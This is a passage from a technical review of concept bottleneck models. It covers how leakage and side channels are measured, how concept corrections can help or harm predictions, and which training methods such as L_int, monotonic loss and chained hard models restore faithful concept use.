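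Parisini and colleagues found that OIS was fairly high even for hard CBMs, which they treat as free of leakage. Retraining the small networks also changed OIS so much that it rarely distinguished models with different amounts of leakage. The formula may explain some of the bias, because squaring the differences penalises a score as much for predicting other concepts too badly as for predicting them too well. But hard CBMs are also an imperfect baseline for zero leakage, because rounding removes fine differences between scores but a concept predictor's mistakes can still depend on the label or on other concepts.

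The niche impurity score (NIS) can detect information that is spread across several units, including information no single unit carries alone, which pairwise comparisons miss. For each true concept, it sets aside the units most closely related to that concept and measures how well the remaining units predict it, then averages over concepts and over different cut-offs. A value of 0.5 means that the remaining units do no better than chance. But NIS subtracts no baseline, so concepts that naturally occur together, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, raise it even in a perfect model. That may be why Parisini and colleagues found that NIS was very high for hard CBMs and tended to fall as leakage rose. Researchers still use both purity measures. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for instance, cites low OIS and NIS values as evidence that its training method reduces leakage.

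Neither OIS nor NIS detects poor grounding. Raman and colleagues calculated both for their models of triangles and squares. The models' concept scores could change greatly when irrelevant parts of the picture changed, yet OIS and NIS indicated no impurity in any model at any depth. Both measures compare the scores with the true concepts on unaltered pictures, where the scores were correct. CTL and ICL have the same limitation.

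Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take the true concepts as given instead of subtracting their information:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c and ĉ stand for all the concepts together. The result is how much information the scores add about the label once every true concept value is known.

The conditional measure can be positive when CTL is zero. Suppose there are four equally common species, one for each combination of large or small and striped or plain, and the only concept is "large", but its unit tracks stripes. The true size and the score each carry 1 bit about the species, so CTL is zero. The score adds a second bit once the true size is known, so the conditional measure is 1 bit. Conversely, the conditional measure can be zero when CTL is positive. If the concept list is complete, H(y | c) is zero, so the measure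 is zero whatever the scores contain. It therefore misses the crow model whose "black wings" score encodes the species.

To estimate the conditional measure, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. The difference between their average log losses is the estimate. (Debole and colleagues' LEAK also compares label classifiers, but uses F1 scores.)

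The team tested the method on artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts, varying how many input features influenced the scores but not the true concepts. The leakage estimates generally fell as the team reduced this number, most consistently with boosted decision trees as the classifiers. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true leakage can't be negative. The experiments show whether the estimates move in the right direction, but not whether they match the true amount of leakage. In a preliminary test on joint CBMs, estimated leakage fell as λ rose.

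Makonnen and colleagues also propose dividing the result by I(y; x | c), the extra information available in the input x. The measure would then be the share of that information that has leaked, which would make models trained on different tasks easier to compare.

### Swapping concept predictors

All of these measures require true concept values, but Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) use a test that doesn't in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They train several CBMs from different random starting points and connect the concept predictor of one to the label predictor of another. If "black wings" means the same thing in both models, the combination should be about as accurate as the original models.

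In the cats and dogs example, some models will by chance score "fur" above "tail" for cats, and others will do so for dogs. Each model is nearly always right with its own label predictor, but nearly always wrong with the label predictor of a model that uses the opposite code.

On CUB, with species-level concept labels and λ = 1, swapping label predictors between models made almost no difference to accuracy. Five joint models averaged 70.7% with their own label predictors and 70.2% over the 20 possible swaps. The label predictors were 99.5% accurate when given the true concepts.

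The pair also ran the test on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and a five-class label that depends on shape and colour. They compared joint training with two methods meant to stop a concept predictor from encoding information in a way that only its own label predictor can decode.

Multi-head training connects one concept predictor to five label predictors and averages their gradients, so a code useful to only one of them should get little reinforcement. Five linear predictors with identical inputs would converge on the same solution, so the method sets a different random 20% of the concept scores to zero for each one. Reliability-aware training continues from there, measuring how well the model detects each concept on validation images and how much several concept predictors disagree about it on a given image. It then penalises label predictions that are sensitive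 to unreliable concepts.

| λ | Training | Accuracy with own label predictor | Accuracy after swap | Concept accuracy | Label predictor's accuracy on true concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Joint | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | Joint | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.1 | Multi-head | 100% | 48.6% | 62.3% | 48.2% |
| 0.1 | Reliability-aware | 100% | 50.5% | 62.3% | 55.7% |
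| 0.01 | Joint | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |
| 0.01 | Multi-head | 100% | 27.1% | 52.9% | 29.2% |
| 0.01 | Reliability-aware | 100% | 29.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% |

With a weak concept loss, swapped models did little better than chance (20%), while the original models were almost perfect. The new methods roughly doubled swapped accuracy at λ = 0.1 but helped much less at 0.01. Accuracy varied widely between swaps, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points at these two settings. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez see this variation as a further sign of private codes, a few of which match by chance.

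Raising λ to 1 eliminated the problem in this task without either new method. The methods are therefore most relevant when a developer can't rely on a strong concept loss, for example because the concept labels are noisy. There was little to fix on CUB, where multi-head training reached 71.4% accuracy and reliability-aware training reached 69.2%. Averaging gradients also can't prevent a code that all five label predictors learn to use, since they all train on the same concept predictor.

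The experiment also doesn't show that swapping finds problems that simpler tests miss. In the models that failed, concept accuracy was close to chance (50%), so comparing scores with true concepts would also have revealed the failures. A stronger demonstration would use a code that leaves concept accuracy high, as in the cats and dogs example.

Passing the test means only that separately trained models agree with one another. The CUB models all began from the same pretrained network and learned from the same concept labels, so they may share faults. If they all predict leg colour from the bird's head, for example, a swap will not reveal it.

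Disagreement between the models can still reveal an unreliable score for a single photograph. For a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five concept predictors gave "grey legs" scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the label predictor misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird. Across the test set, disagreement about the concepts correlated strongly with disagreement about the label (rank correlation 0.93).

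### A model with almost no measured leakage

Real datasets make it hard to tell whether a low leakage score is accurate, because nobody knows the exact rule connecting concepts to labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020. Of these, 72 used CUB, and the ten most common datasets all had noisy, missing or subjective concept labels. The team therefore built two artificial benchmarks with known rules.

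One dataset contains pictures of 7,680 robots of two types, "Glorps" and "Drents". A robot's type depends on features such as its head, its mouth and whether its feet are pointy or flat. The feet come in ten shapes, of which only six appear in the training data. To imitate a developer who doesn't know the right concepts, the team replaced "pointy feet" with one concept for each of those six shapes. In the test set, 40% of the robots have one of the other four foot shapes, so all their foot concepts are false and don't indicate whether their feet are pointy.

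The team calculated CTL and ICL for four kinds of model trained on this list: an ordinary CBM, a CEM, ProbCBM (which treats each concept as a random variable), and ECBM (an energy-based model). For the last column of the table, the team replaced concept scores with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no, and recorded the change in accuracy on the robots where it intervened.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change after receiving its own rounded answers |
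| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

Until someone corrects a concept, ECBM predicts the label directly from its encoding of the image and doesn't use the concept scores. Hiding label information in the scores wouldn't improve those predictions, so training doesn't put it there, and ECBM looks the most faithful of the four by CTL and ICL. The figures come from a single training run, but ECBM's design explains its result.

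Conversely, the ordinary CBM has a CTL well above zero, even though its label predictor was trained only on true concept values and so could not have learned a code in the scores. CTL and ICL measure what the scores contain, regardless of how the label predictor uses them.

In such cases, Espinosa Zarlenga treats a bypass as a representation shared by all the concepts, so any label information in it counts as leakage. Under that definition, one would measure the image encoding that ECBM uses and get a very different result.

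Even then, a representation can contain information that the label predictor barely uses. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could predict from the CEM's vectors, with 99% accuracy, whether the feet were pointy. But in three of the four training runs that the team examined, the label predictor hadn't learned to use the information in this form. The difference between pointy and flat feet moved its output by less than 2 logits for these robots, compared with 8 to 13 for robots with familiar feet.

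The test with rounded answers is closer to a measure of use, and it doesn't require the true concepts. Rounding changes no answers, so any loss of accuracy must come from the other information it removes. In a CEM, it removes the mixture of the two vectors, and in ECBM it makes the model predict from concepts instead of from the image. Some of the removed information may be legitimate. A score of 0.55 indicates uncertainty about a concept, and rounding it to 1 discards that uncertainty. Comparing the results for rounded and true answers is also useful. In a label-free CBM with concept labels from CLIP, replacing the scores with the model's own rounded answers lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and replacing them with the true answers lowered it by 14.7, so most of the loss came from overwriting the scores, whatever the new values were.

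In the other benchmark, models judge whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block is correct, and the board is valid only if all of them are. If each concept is wrong independently 1% of the time, a model will reject 1 − 0.99²⁷ = 24% of valid boards, and an error rate of 3% raises this to 56%. When Skirzyński and colleagues made the digits harder to read, the concept predictors became only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. How accurate the concepts need to be therefore depends on the rule that uses them. The team recommends using the benchmarks to diagnose models rather than rank them, since real tasks are less tidy and accuracy on them may be lower.

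### What each test can detect

Side channels require separate tests, which can also give conflicting results. The bypass gap of Saralajew and colleagues reveals a side channel only if the channel supplies information that the concept scores lack. In the crow model that predicts its concepts correctly but doesn't use them, the gap is zero because a probe can identify every species from those concepts. Debot and Marra's SIS does reveal the problem, because the model gives all three species the same label when the side channel is held constant.

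In the table, "model internals" means access to values that the user doesn't normally see, or the ability to replace values inside the model.

| Test | Failures it can detect | True concepts | Model internals | Retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept accuracy | Misnamed concepts | Yes | No | No |
| CTL and ICL | Leakage | Yes | No | No |
| OIS and NIS | Leakage between concepts | Yes | No | Small extra networks |
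| Conditional information | Leakage, if the concept list is incomplete | Yes | No | Two extra classifiers |
| Bypass gap | Bypassing, if the side channel adds information that the scores lack | No | No | A probe |
| SIS | Bypassing | No | Yes | No |
| Hiding or changing the named part | Poor grounding | Part locations or edited images | No | No |
| Swapping concept predictors | Leakage and misnamed concepts, if they differ between training runs | No | Yes | Several full models |
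| The model's own rounded answers | Leakage, and bypassing in designs such as CEM and ECBM | No | Yes | No |
| Interventions with true concepts | Leakage and misnamed concepts, and bypassing if the label barely responds | Yes | Yes | No |

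## Does correcting a concept correct the prediction?

Correcting a concept score to its true value can make the prediction worse. Suppose a model adds a concept score ĉ to the output z of a side channel, so its prediction is f = ĉ + z. For one image, ĉ is 0.6 and z is 0.4, so the prediction matches the true label of 1. The concept is present in the image, so a user raises ĉ to 1. The side channel still adds the 0.4 that had offset the error in ĉ, and the prediction becomes 1.4.

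Correcting a concept can also make the prediction worse in a model without a side channel. Suppose the label is the sum of two concepts, the first present and the second absent, and the model scores them 0.6 and 0.4, so it correctly predicts 1. Correcting only the first concept again gives 1.4, but correcting the second as well brings the prediction back to 1. In the model with the side channel, the user has no further concept to correct.

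### Simulated experts

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who always knows the true concept values, and measured a model's error as the expert corrected more of its concept predictions. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten clinical measures lowered the error on the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others without corrections, but best once the expert had corrected all ten measures. This is expected, because only its label predictor was trained on true concept values.

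Replacing all the concept scores with true values slightly increased the error of one knee model, a joint model trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 1. The concept loss was so weak that the scores had diverged from the concepts, and the label predictor had learned to use the altered scores.

The team was puzzled that corrections helped less when the label predictor was linear, although accuracy before correction was similar. Perhaps the severity grade isn't a linear function of the clinical measures. Errors in the concept scores could hide that limitation until an expert corrects them.

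On the bird photographs, the sequential and joint models passed on logits, which have no true value to copy in, so the team used the 5th percentile of a concept's training logits for "absent" and the 95th for "present". They corrected related attributes, such as all the wing colours, as a group, and only those visible in the photograph. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups were corrected, and the independent model again benefited most. Corrections also worked better in a joint model that passed on probabilities than in one that passed on logits, even though the probability model was less accurate before correction.

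These bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated expert never makes a mistake, and the "true" values come from the species lists, so each correction also reveals part of the species' identity. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) estimated how accurately one could name the species from the corrected values alone. The accuracy was 49.5% with 40% of the concept groups known, 86.4% with 60%, and 100% with all of them. A model whose accuracy rises steeply with corrections on CUB may therefore be doing little more than matching the corrected values to a species.

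### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Correcting a concept should be most useful when the image is unlike the training data, because that is when a model makes the most mistakes. An expert may still see a bone spur in a noisy X-ray that the model misreads. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that side channels can spoil such corrections, an effect they call leakage poisoning. They added noise to test photographs by turning up to 10% of the pixel values fully dark or fully bright, then corrected randomly chosen groups of concepts. The table shows species accuracy on CUB with all 112 concepts, in percent.

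| Model | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, none corrected | Noisy, 40% corrected | Noisy, 80% corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary joint CBM | 98.0 | 14.4 | 77.6 | 96.6 | 98.0 |
| CEM | 98.8 | 9.7 | 68.3 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| CBM with extra unnamed units | 98.1 | 9.0 | 43.2 | 87.6 | 93.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM with a residual | 88.1 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 40.6 | 50.3 |
| Corrected values alone, no photograph | 100 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 98.7 | 100 |

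In the ordinary CBM, each correction overwrites a score with a constant. Once the expert has corrected every concept, nothing from the photograph reaches the label predictor, so noise in the photograph can't affect the prediction. In a CEM, correcting "black wings" to "present" selects the vector v⁺, but the network computed that vector from the noisy photograph. A residual is worse, because no correction changes it. On CIFAR-10, with 143 concepts labelled by CLIP, the CEM's accuracy after all corrections was 90.6% on clean images and 75.3% on noisy ones, while the ordinary CBM's was 89.3% on both.

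The team proposes a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After someone corrects a set of concepts S, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only the true values of S. The post-hoc model with a residual fell far short of this. With 40% of the groups corrected, it correctly identified 18.7% of the noisy bird photographs, so a user would have done better with the corrected values alone. The CEM met the standard at 40% but missed it at 80%. The ordinary CBM also missed it slightly at 80%, so a small shortfall doesn't prove that a side channel caused it.

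To reduce poisoning, the team built MixCEM, which represents a concept's "present" and "absent" states by vectors that are the same for every image, plus adjustments that depend on the image:

vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × adjustment

H(p) is the uncertainty of the concept score p in bits. A score of 0.5 has an uncertainty of 1 bit, which removes the adjustment, while a score of 0.95 keeps 71% of it. The team had found that concept scores become less certain on noisy images, so the formula should weaken the side channel when it is least reliable. A further loss trains the model to predict the label from only the fixed vectors and true concepts.

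With 40% of the concept groups corrected, MixCEM correctly identified 90.8% of the birds in noisy images, compared with 68.3% for the CEM. But IntCEM, a CEM trained with simulated corrections, reached 90.3%, so most of the gain on the full list of concepts doesn't require MixCEM's design. MixCEM's advantage was greater with incomplete lists. On AwA2 with a tenth of its concepts, the reported improvements on noisy images were up to about 48% over the CEM and 41% over IntCEM. Even after every correction, though, MixCEM classified 98.0% of clean photographs correctly and only 83.7% of noisy ones. The formula also depends on the model being unsure of its concepts when an image is unusual, and a model that is confidently wrong would still apply the misleading adjustment.

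Koh and colleagues tested unfamiliar backgrounds rather than noise, using a version of CUB in which each species appears against one type of background in training and a different one in testing. Their joint CBM had an error rate of 48.2% on the new backgrounds, compared with 62.7% for a standard network. They suggest that a CBM relies less on the background because species with different backgrounds share concepts. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the test with an incomplete concept list and corrected every concept, MixCEM was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than IntCEM. With the full list and no corrections, however, the ordinary CBM did better than MixCEM.

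### The case for keeping some leakage

If side channels interfere with corrections, developers could remove them. In his 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga rejects this because complete concept lists are rare. Annotating concepts is expensive, and a developer can't know in advance which ones a future task will need. He says automatically generated lists don't solve the problem, because models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. (Some of that gap may come from concepts that the models recognise badly, not from missing ones.) He therefore asks what kind of extra information a model can use while still responding to corrections.

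His answer is benign leakage, which he defines by two conditions. Suppose the model's representation of each concept, Ĉᵢ, consists of a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it does not change. R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i".

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

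Sufficiency means that the remainders contain all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the true concepts. Localization means that the part of the model's representation that a correction changes adds as much information about the label to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

In the earlier example, four species differ in size and stripes, and "large" is the only named concept. If the remainder encodes stripes, it and the "large" score each supply one of the two bits needed to identify the species, so both conditions hold. If the remainder encodes the species itself, it is still sufficient, but the "large" score adds no further information. Localization then fails, and the label predictor can ignore any correction of the bird's size.

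To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures label errors after every concept has its true value:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

The term g(x | C := c) is the model's representation of the input x once all the corrections are in place. Suppose that corrections affect only the concept parts and that the label predictor is flexible enough. When L_Y is the cross-entropy loss, the lowest L_int it can reach is then

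H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training can't change H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known, so minimising L_int maximises I(Y; R | C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition. Independent training is the limiting case in which L_int gets all the weight.

L_int doesn't enforce localization, because a remainder that encodes the species minimises it just as well as one that encodes only stripes. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks usually won't learn to encode the species in the remainder, because they tend to learn the simplest solution that works. The true concept values are already available when the model computes L_int, so the remainder doesn't need to encode them again.

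He tested this on CUB with 22 concepts, using a CBM with 500 unnamed units, the number that had made Marcou and colleagues' model almost unresponsive to corrections. With L_int, the model responded strongly. Before any corrections, it classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM. Its concept scores were about as good as the independent CBM's, with an average AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.939.

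He also compared the five inputs that each model's linear label predictor weighted most heavily for each species. On average, the leaky model trained with L_int shared 4.31 of its top five with the independent model. Two independent models trained from different starting points shared 4.45. The leaky model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that people who consider the independent model interpretable have little reason not to say the same of the leaky model trained with L_int.

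The overlap is good evidence that L_int changed how the label predictor weighs the named concepts, but weaker evidence of how much those concepts matter for a particular prediction. If each of the 500 unnamed units has a twentieth of the effect of a leading concept, the units together can outweigh all five leading concepts. Holding the side channel constant, as in the SIS test, would measure the named concepts' influence more directly.

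Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may harm corrections on unfamiliar inputs and may encourage models to exploit misleading correlations. He sets these risks aside, mainly because all kinds of neural networks learn such shortcuts. That reasoning applies better to misleading correlations than to leakage poisoning, because an ordinary CBM is immune to poisoning once a person has corrected every concept. In the noise test, models with side channels remained vulnerable even with every concept corrected.

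### Responding to corrections without relying on the displayed concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga treats a good response to corrections as a test of whether a model uses its concepts, but one of his experiments shows why the test isn't conclusive. He took an ordinary network, chose 22 units near its output, and trained it with L_int as though those units were concept scores, but with no concept loss. The trained network responded to corrections, and the units' values predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

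He takes this striking result as a sign that L_int encourages localization. But the other units in the same layer also fed the label predictor, so the 22 units weren't a bottleneck, and the network could have predicted a species with little input from them. The network's response to corrections shows that the label predictor had learned to use true concept values when someone supplied them, but not how much it relied on the network's own, less accurate values.

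A model could respond perfectly to corrections even if none of its uncorrected predictions depended on the displayed concept scores. Suppose a classifier of crows, ravens and gulls predicts the species from the concepts if any concept score is exactly 0 or 1, as it would be after a correction, and otherwise uses a side channel. ECBM, the energy-based model from the robot benchmark, works in much the same way.

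Correcting concepts doesn't always remove the influence of unnamed information. In Marcou and colleagues' results, the leaky model trained with L_int was more accurate after several corrections than the independent CBM was with all 22 concepts corrected. A person who reads only the leaky model's concept scores will therefore still miss part of the reason for its answer.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

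In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, with Espinosa Zarlenga as a co-author, showed that benign leakage as he had defined it doesn't guarantee safe corrections. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the model's average loss after the correction and R_∅ its average loss with no correction. A positive value means that true information made the model worse. They call the harm "partial" when S leaves out some of the concepts and "endpoint" when S contains all of them.

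They prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The proof uses a case with one named concept c and one hidden factor u, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is y = c + bu for some number b, say 10. The concept predictor outputs ĉ, which is wrong 1% of the time. The side channel z is 1 if ĉ and u differ and 0 if they match. The label predictor can recover u by checking whether ĉ and z differ, so it predicts ĉ + 10 if they differ and ĉ if they match.

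Suppose that c and u are both 1, so that the label is 11, and that the concept predictor wrongly answers 0.

| | Concept value | Side channel | Recovered u | Prediction | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

The correction fixes the concept but makes the side channel misleading, because z was computed from the wrong answer. The error grows from 1 to 10, and the average squared error over all cases rises from 0.01 to 1. Yet the side channel supplies all but 0.08 of the 1 bit needed for sufficiency. Increasing b can make the increase in error arbitrarily large without changing either information measure.

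In the theorem's example, the correction only makes the errors larger, and the share of wrong predictions stays at 1%. L_int, the loss after correction, would also be high. Training with it would favour a side channel that records u directly, which is just as accurate and does no harm. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that his conditions can't guarantee a good response to correction, because the response also depends on the label predictor. The theorem adds that a model can come very close to meeting both conditions and still be badly damaged by a correction.

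The stronger objection to L_int concerns partial corrections. L_int measures the loss only when every concept is right, but a person using a model with 50 concepts will probably check just a few. In the opening example with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, L_int is zero, although correcting only the first concept spoils the prediction. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

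L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S plus i) − ℓ(S))]

Here ℓ(S) is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in S, and i is one more concept. The team draws S and i at random during training so that the model is trained on both early and late corrections. They also stop this loss from changing the concept predictor, because training might otherwise reduce the penalty by distorting the predictor's scores.

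The first test of the two losses used artificial data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 hidden ones. Five named concepts are few enough to check all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders of making them. Without either loss, 84% of the orders included a harmful state. L_int eliminated endpoint harm on average but not partial harm, and adding L_mono cut the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone reduced endpoint harm less than L_int did. When the label depended more on the hidden concepts, endpoint harm increased and more orders were harmful, but the worst partial harm didn't increase.

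On CUB, they trained models with unnamed units on the 80 different sets of 50 concepts mentioned earlier and tried 512 random orders of correction for each. Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019. The harm from partial corrections was a different matter:

| Training | Worst partial harm, average | Orders with a harmful state | Species accuracy | Concept error (mean squared) |
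| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With L_int | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% | 0.156 |
| With L_int and L_mono | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% | 0.146 |

With L_int, correcting all the concepts no longer made predictions worse on average, but for nine in ten correction orders the model still did worse at some point than with no corrections. L_mono reduced this share to about half. Neither loss had much effect on species accuracy. Concept error was lowest with neither loss, at 0.141. L_int raised it slightly, and L_mono only partly reversed the increase.

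The share of harmful orders overstates the problem, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises at any point, however slightly. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a rise of 0.0054 means the probability of the correct species falls by about half a percent of its value. But averages can hide much greater harm to individual predictions, which is what a radiologist with one patient would care about. Some of the harm may also come from false corrections, because the "true" values in this test come from CUB's per-image annotations, which contain many mistakes.

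Verghese and colleagues' explanation is that a correction changes the concept score but not the side channel, so the label predictor receives a combination that didn't occur in training. They point out that this can happen even with a complete concept list, if a person corrects one of two related concepts and leaves the other wrong. L_mono helps by training the label predictor on such combinations, but it doesn't require the model to use its concepts. If the label predictor doesn't use them, no correction can do harm and L_mono is zero. A side channel that encodes the species would also keep L_int low.

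### Corrections by real people

All the experiments so far use a simulated expert who supplies recorded concept values on request. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two online studies with 705 real participants. In one study, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart using concepts such as "striped chest". Each model had six concepts and an independently trained linear label predictor.

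The team randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support. Everyone classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Participants got no feedback on their answers. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
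| Label and concepts that the user could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, and they didn't differ significantly. Concepts did help when the model was wrong, since participants who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right on 68% of those emails, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. For sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, and the label-only group did not. But the concept groups didn't differ significantly from the label-only group here either, so the evidence that concepts add anything to the label is weak.

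About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy to 86% for sparrows, a barely significant improvement over the label alone (p = 0.049), but didn't noticeably improve it for emails. People also classified sparrows more accurately when they changed at least one concept (88% against 79%), but for emails this made no significant difference. The participants who chose to change concepts may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, since excluding the others didn't help in the email study. But if changing the email concepts was useless, even motivated participants would have gained nothing from it.

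Participants' corrections were very different from those of a simulated expert. For sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. For emails, they changed 22% and 9%. If 20 of every 100 email concept values were wrong, participants changed about 4 wrong values and 7 right ones. They may have made some of these changes just to see how the prediction would change, and whether an email conveys "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion. Even so, most wrong values stayed wrong, so partial correction is the normal case.

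Seeing the concepts may also affect trust. Overall trust didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of support, but in both studies, people who changed concepts agreed less that the system could do better than a novice than people who saw only the label did. The team suggests that users who see mistakes in the concepts may discount a model's predictions even when the predictions are good.

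The studies covered only two-way choices with six concepts. For the sparrows, the team picked photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the annotations by hand. Neither model had a side channel, so the studies don't show how well people would do when a true correction makes the prediction worse.

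## Which changes to training restore faithful concept use, and at what cost?

In 2022, Havasi and colleagues tried to remove leakage without losing the accuracy it brings. Hard concepts already block the code in the cats and dogs example, but hard models predicted labels less accurately than soft ones. The team attributed this to an incomplete concept list and a concept predictor that can't represent how concepts occur together, and built a remedy for each. Later methods penalise the extra information directly, make the label predictor more flexible, or try to stop meaningless concepts from working as well as real ones.

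### Predicting concepts in a chain

The team's hard model samples 200 sets of yes-or-no concept values from the concept probabilities, rather than just rounding them. It predicts the label from each set and averages the results, so uncertainty about a concept still makes the answer less certain. The label predictor is trained only on true concept values.

Sampling each concept separately can still produce an animal with both fur and scales, a combination absent from the label predictor's training data. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one at a time and use the earlier predictions as inputs to the later ones. After sampling "yes" for fur, the model can set the probability of scales to zero. Correcting a later concept must also update the earlier ones. If a user says the animal has scales, the model weights each sample by the probability it had given to scales in that sample,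 so samples with fur get zero weight.

The team tested this chained model on CUB and on the records of 17,289 hospital patients. The hospital label is an early warning score from 0 to 15, and the team derived 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", from the patients' vital signs. Both concept lists are complete. In the table, an example's concepts count as right only if all of them are right, which is much stricter than ordinary concept accuracy.

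| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: label | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, chained | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

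On birds, the chained model came within a percentage point of the most accurate soft model, and it did best on the hospital data. The joint model with λ = 0.01 named 82.1% of the birds correctly but almost never got all 112 concepts right.

Leakage explains less of the difference between the models in this table than it seems to. The soft independent model and the ordinary hard model train their concept predictors in the same way, without the label loss, and they tie on the hospital data. On birds the hard model leads by 20 points, probably because the team trained it for 150 passes through the data instead of 60. The hard bird models also had a two-layer label predictor, while the soft ones had a linear one.

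CUB also labels concepts by species, which suits a chain unusually well. After a few answers, only one species' list of concepts may still fit, and the model can fill in the rest without using the image again. The near match between 81.4% and 81.7% suggests that the chained model mostly got a species' whole list right or wrong. Chaining does not improve grounding, since a "black wings" score in a chain depends by design on the answers to other concepts.

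When a simulated expert corrected the concepts, the hard models and the soft independent model improved, and the chained model did best. The soft joint and sequential models got worse and still made mistakes even with every concept correct. In the later noise experiment, however, full correction worked well for the ordinary joint CBM. The chained model takes longer to train. The team reported about 4.6 hours for the chained bird model, compared with 53 minutes for a soft one.

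A developer can estimate how much a soft model gains from its continuous scores before replacing them with hard values. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does this with the conditional measure I(y; ĉ | c), where c denotes the hard values.

### Supplying what the concept list lacks

To handle incomplete concept lists, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for birds. A small extra network is trained to predict these units from the concepts. With the channel on, the model computes the units from the input. With it off, the model samples them from the extra network, so the input can affect the label only through the concepts. Users can leave the channel on when accuracy matters most and turn it off when the concepts must explain the whole prediction.

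The team then trained models on only some of the concept groups. With the side channel on, accuracy matched that of a soft joint model, and with it off, the model did as well as a hard model trained without one. Corrections worked about as well as in a model trained on all the concepts, except that correcting the first one or two groups helped less on CUB. These tests used ordinary test data, so they don't rule out the poisoning that later appeared on noisy images.

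The same design yields a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The score C is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts supply. In the earlier example of four species that differ in size and stripes, "large" supplies one of the two bits, so C is 0.5. On CUB, C reached 1 before the accuracy achievable from true concepts had peaked. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to concepts that help identify the species but aren't visible in the photograph, such as the colour of a hidden belly.

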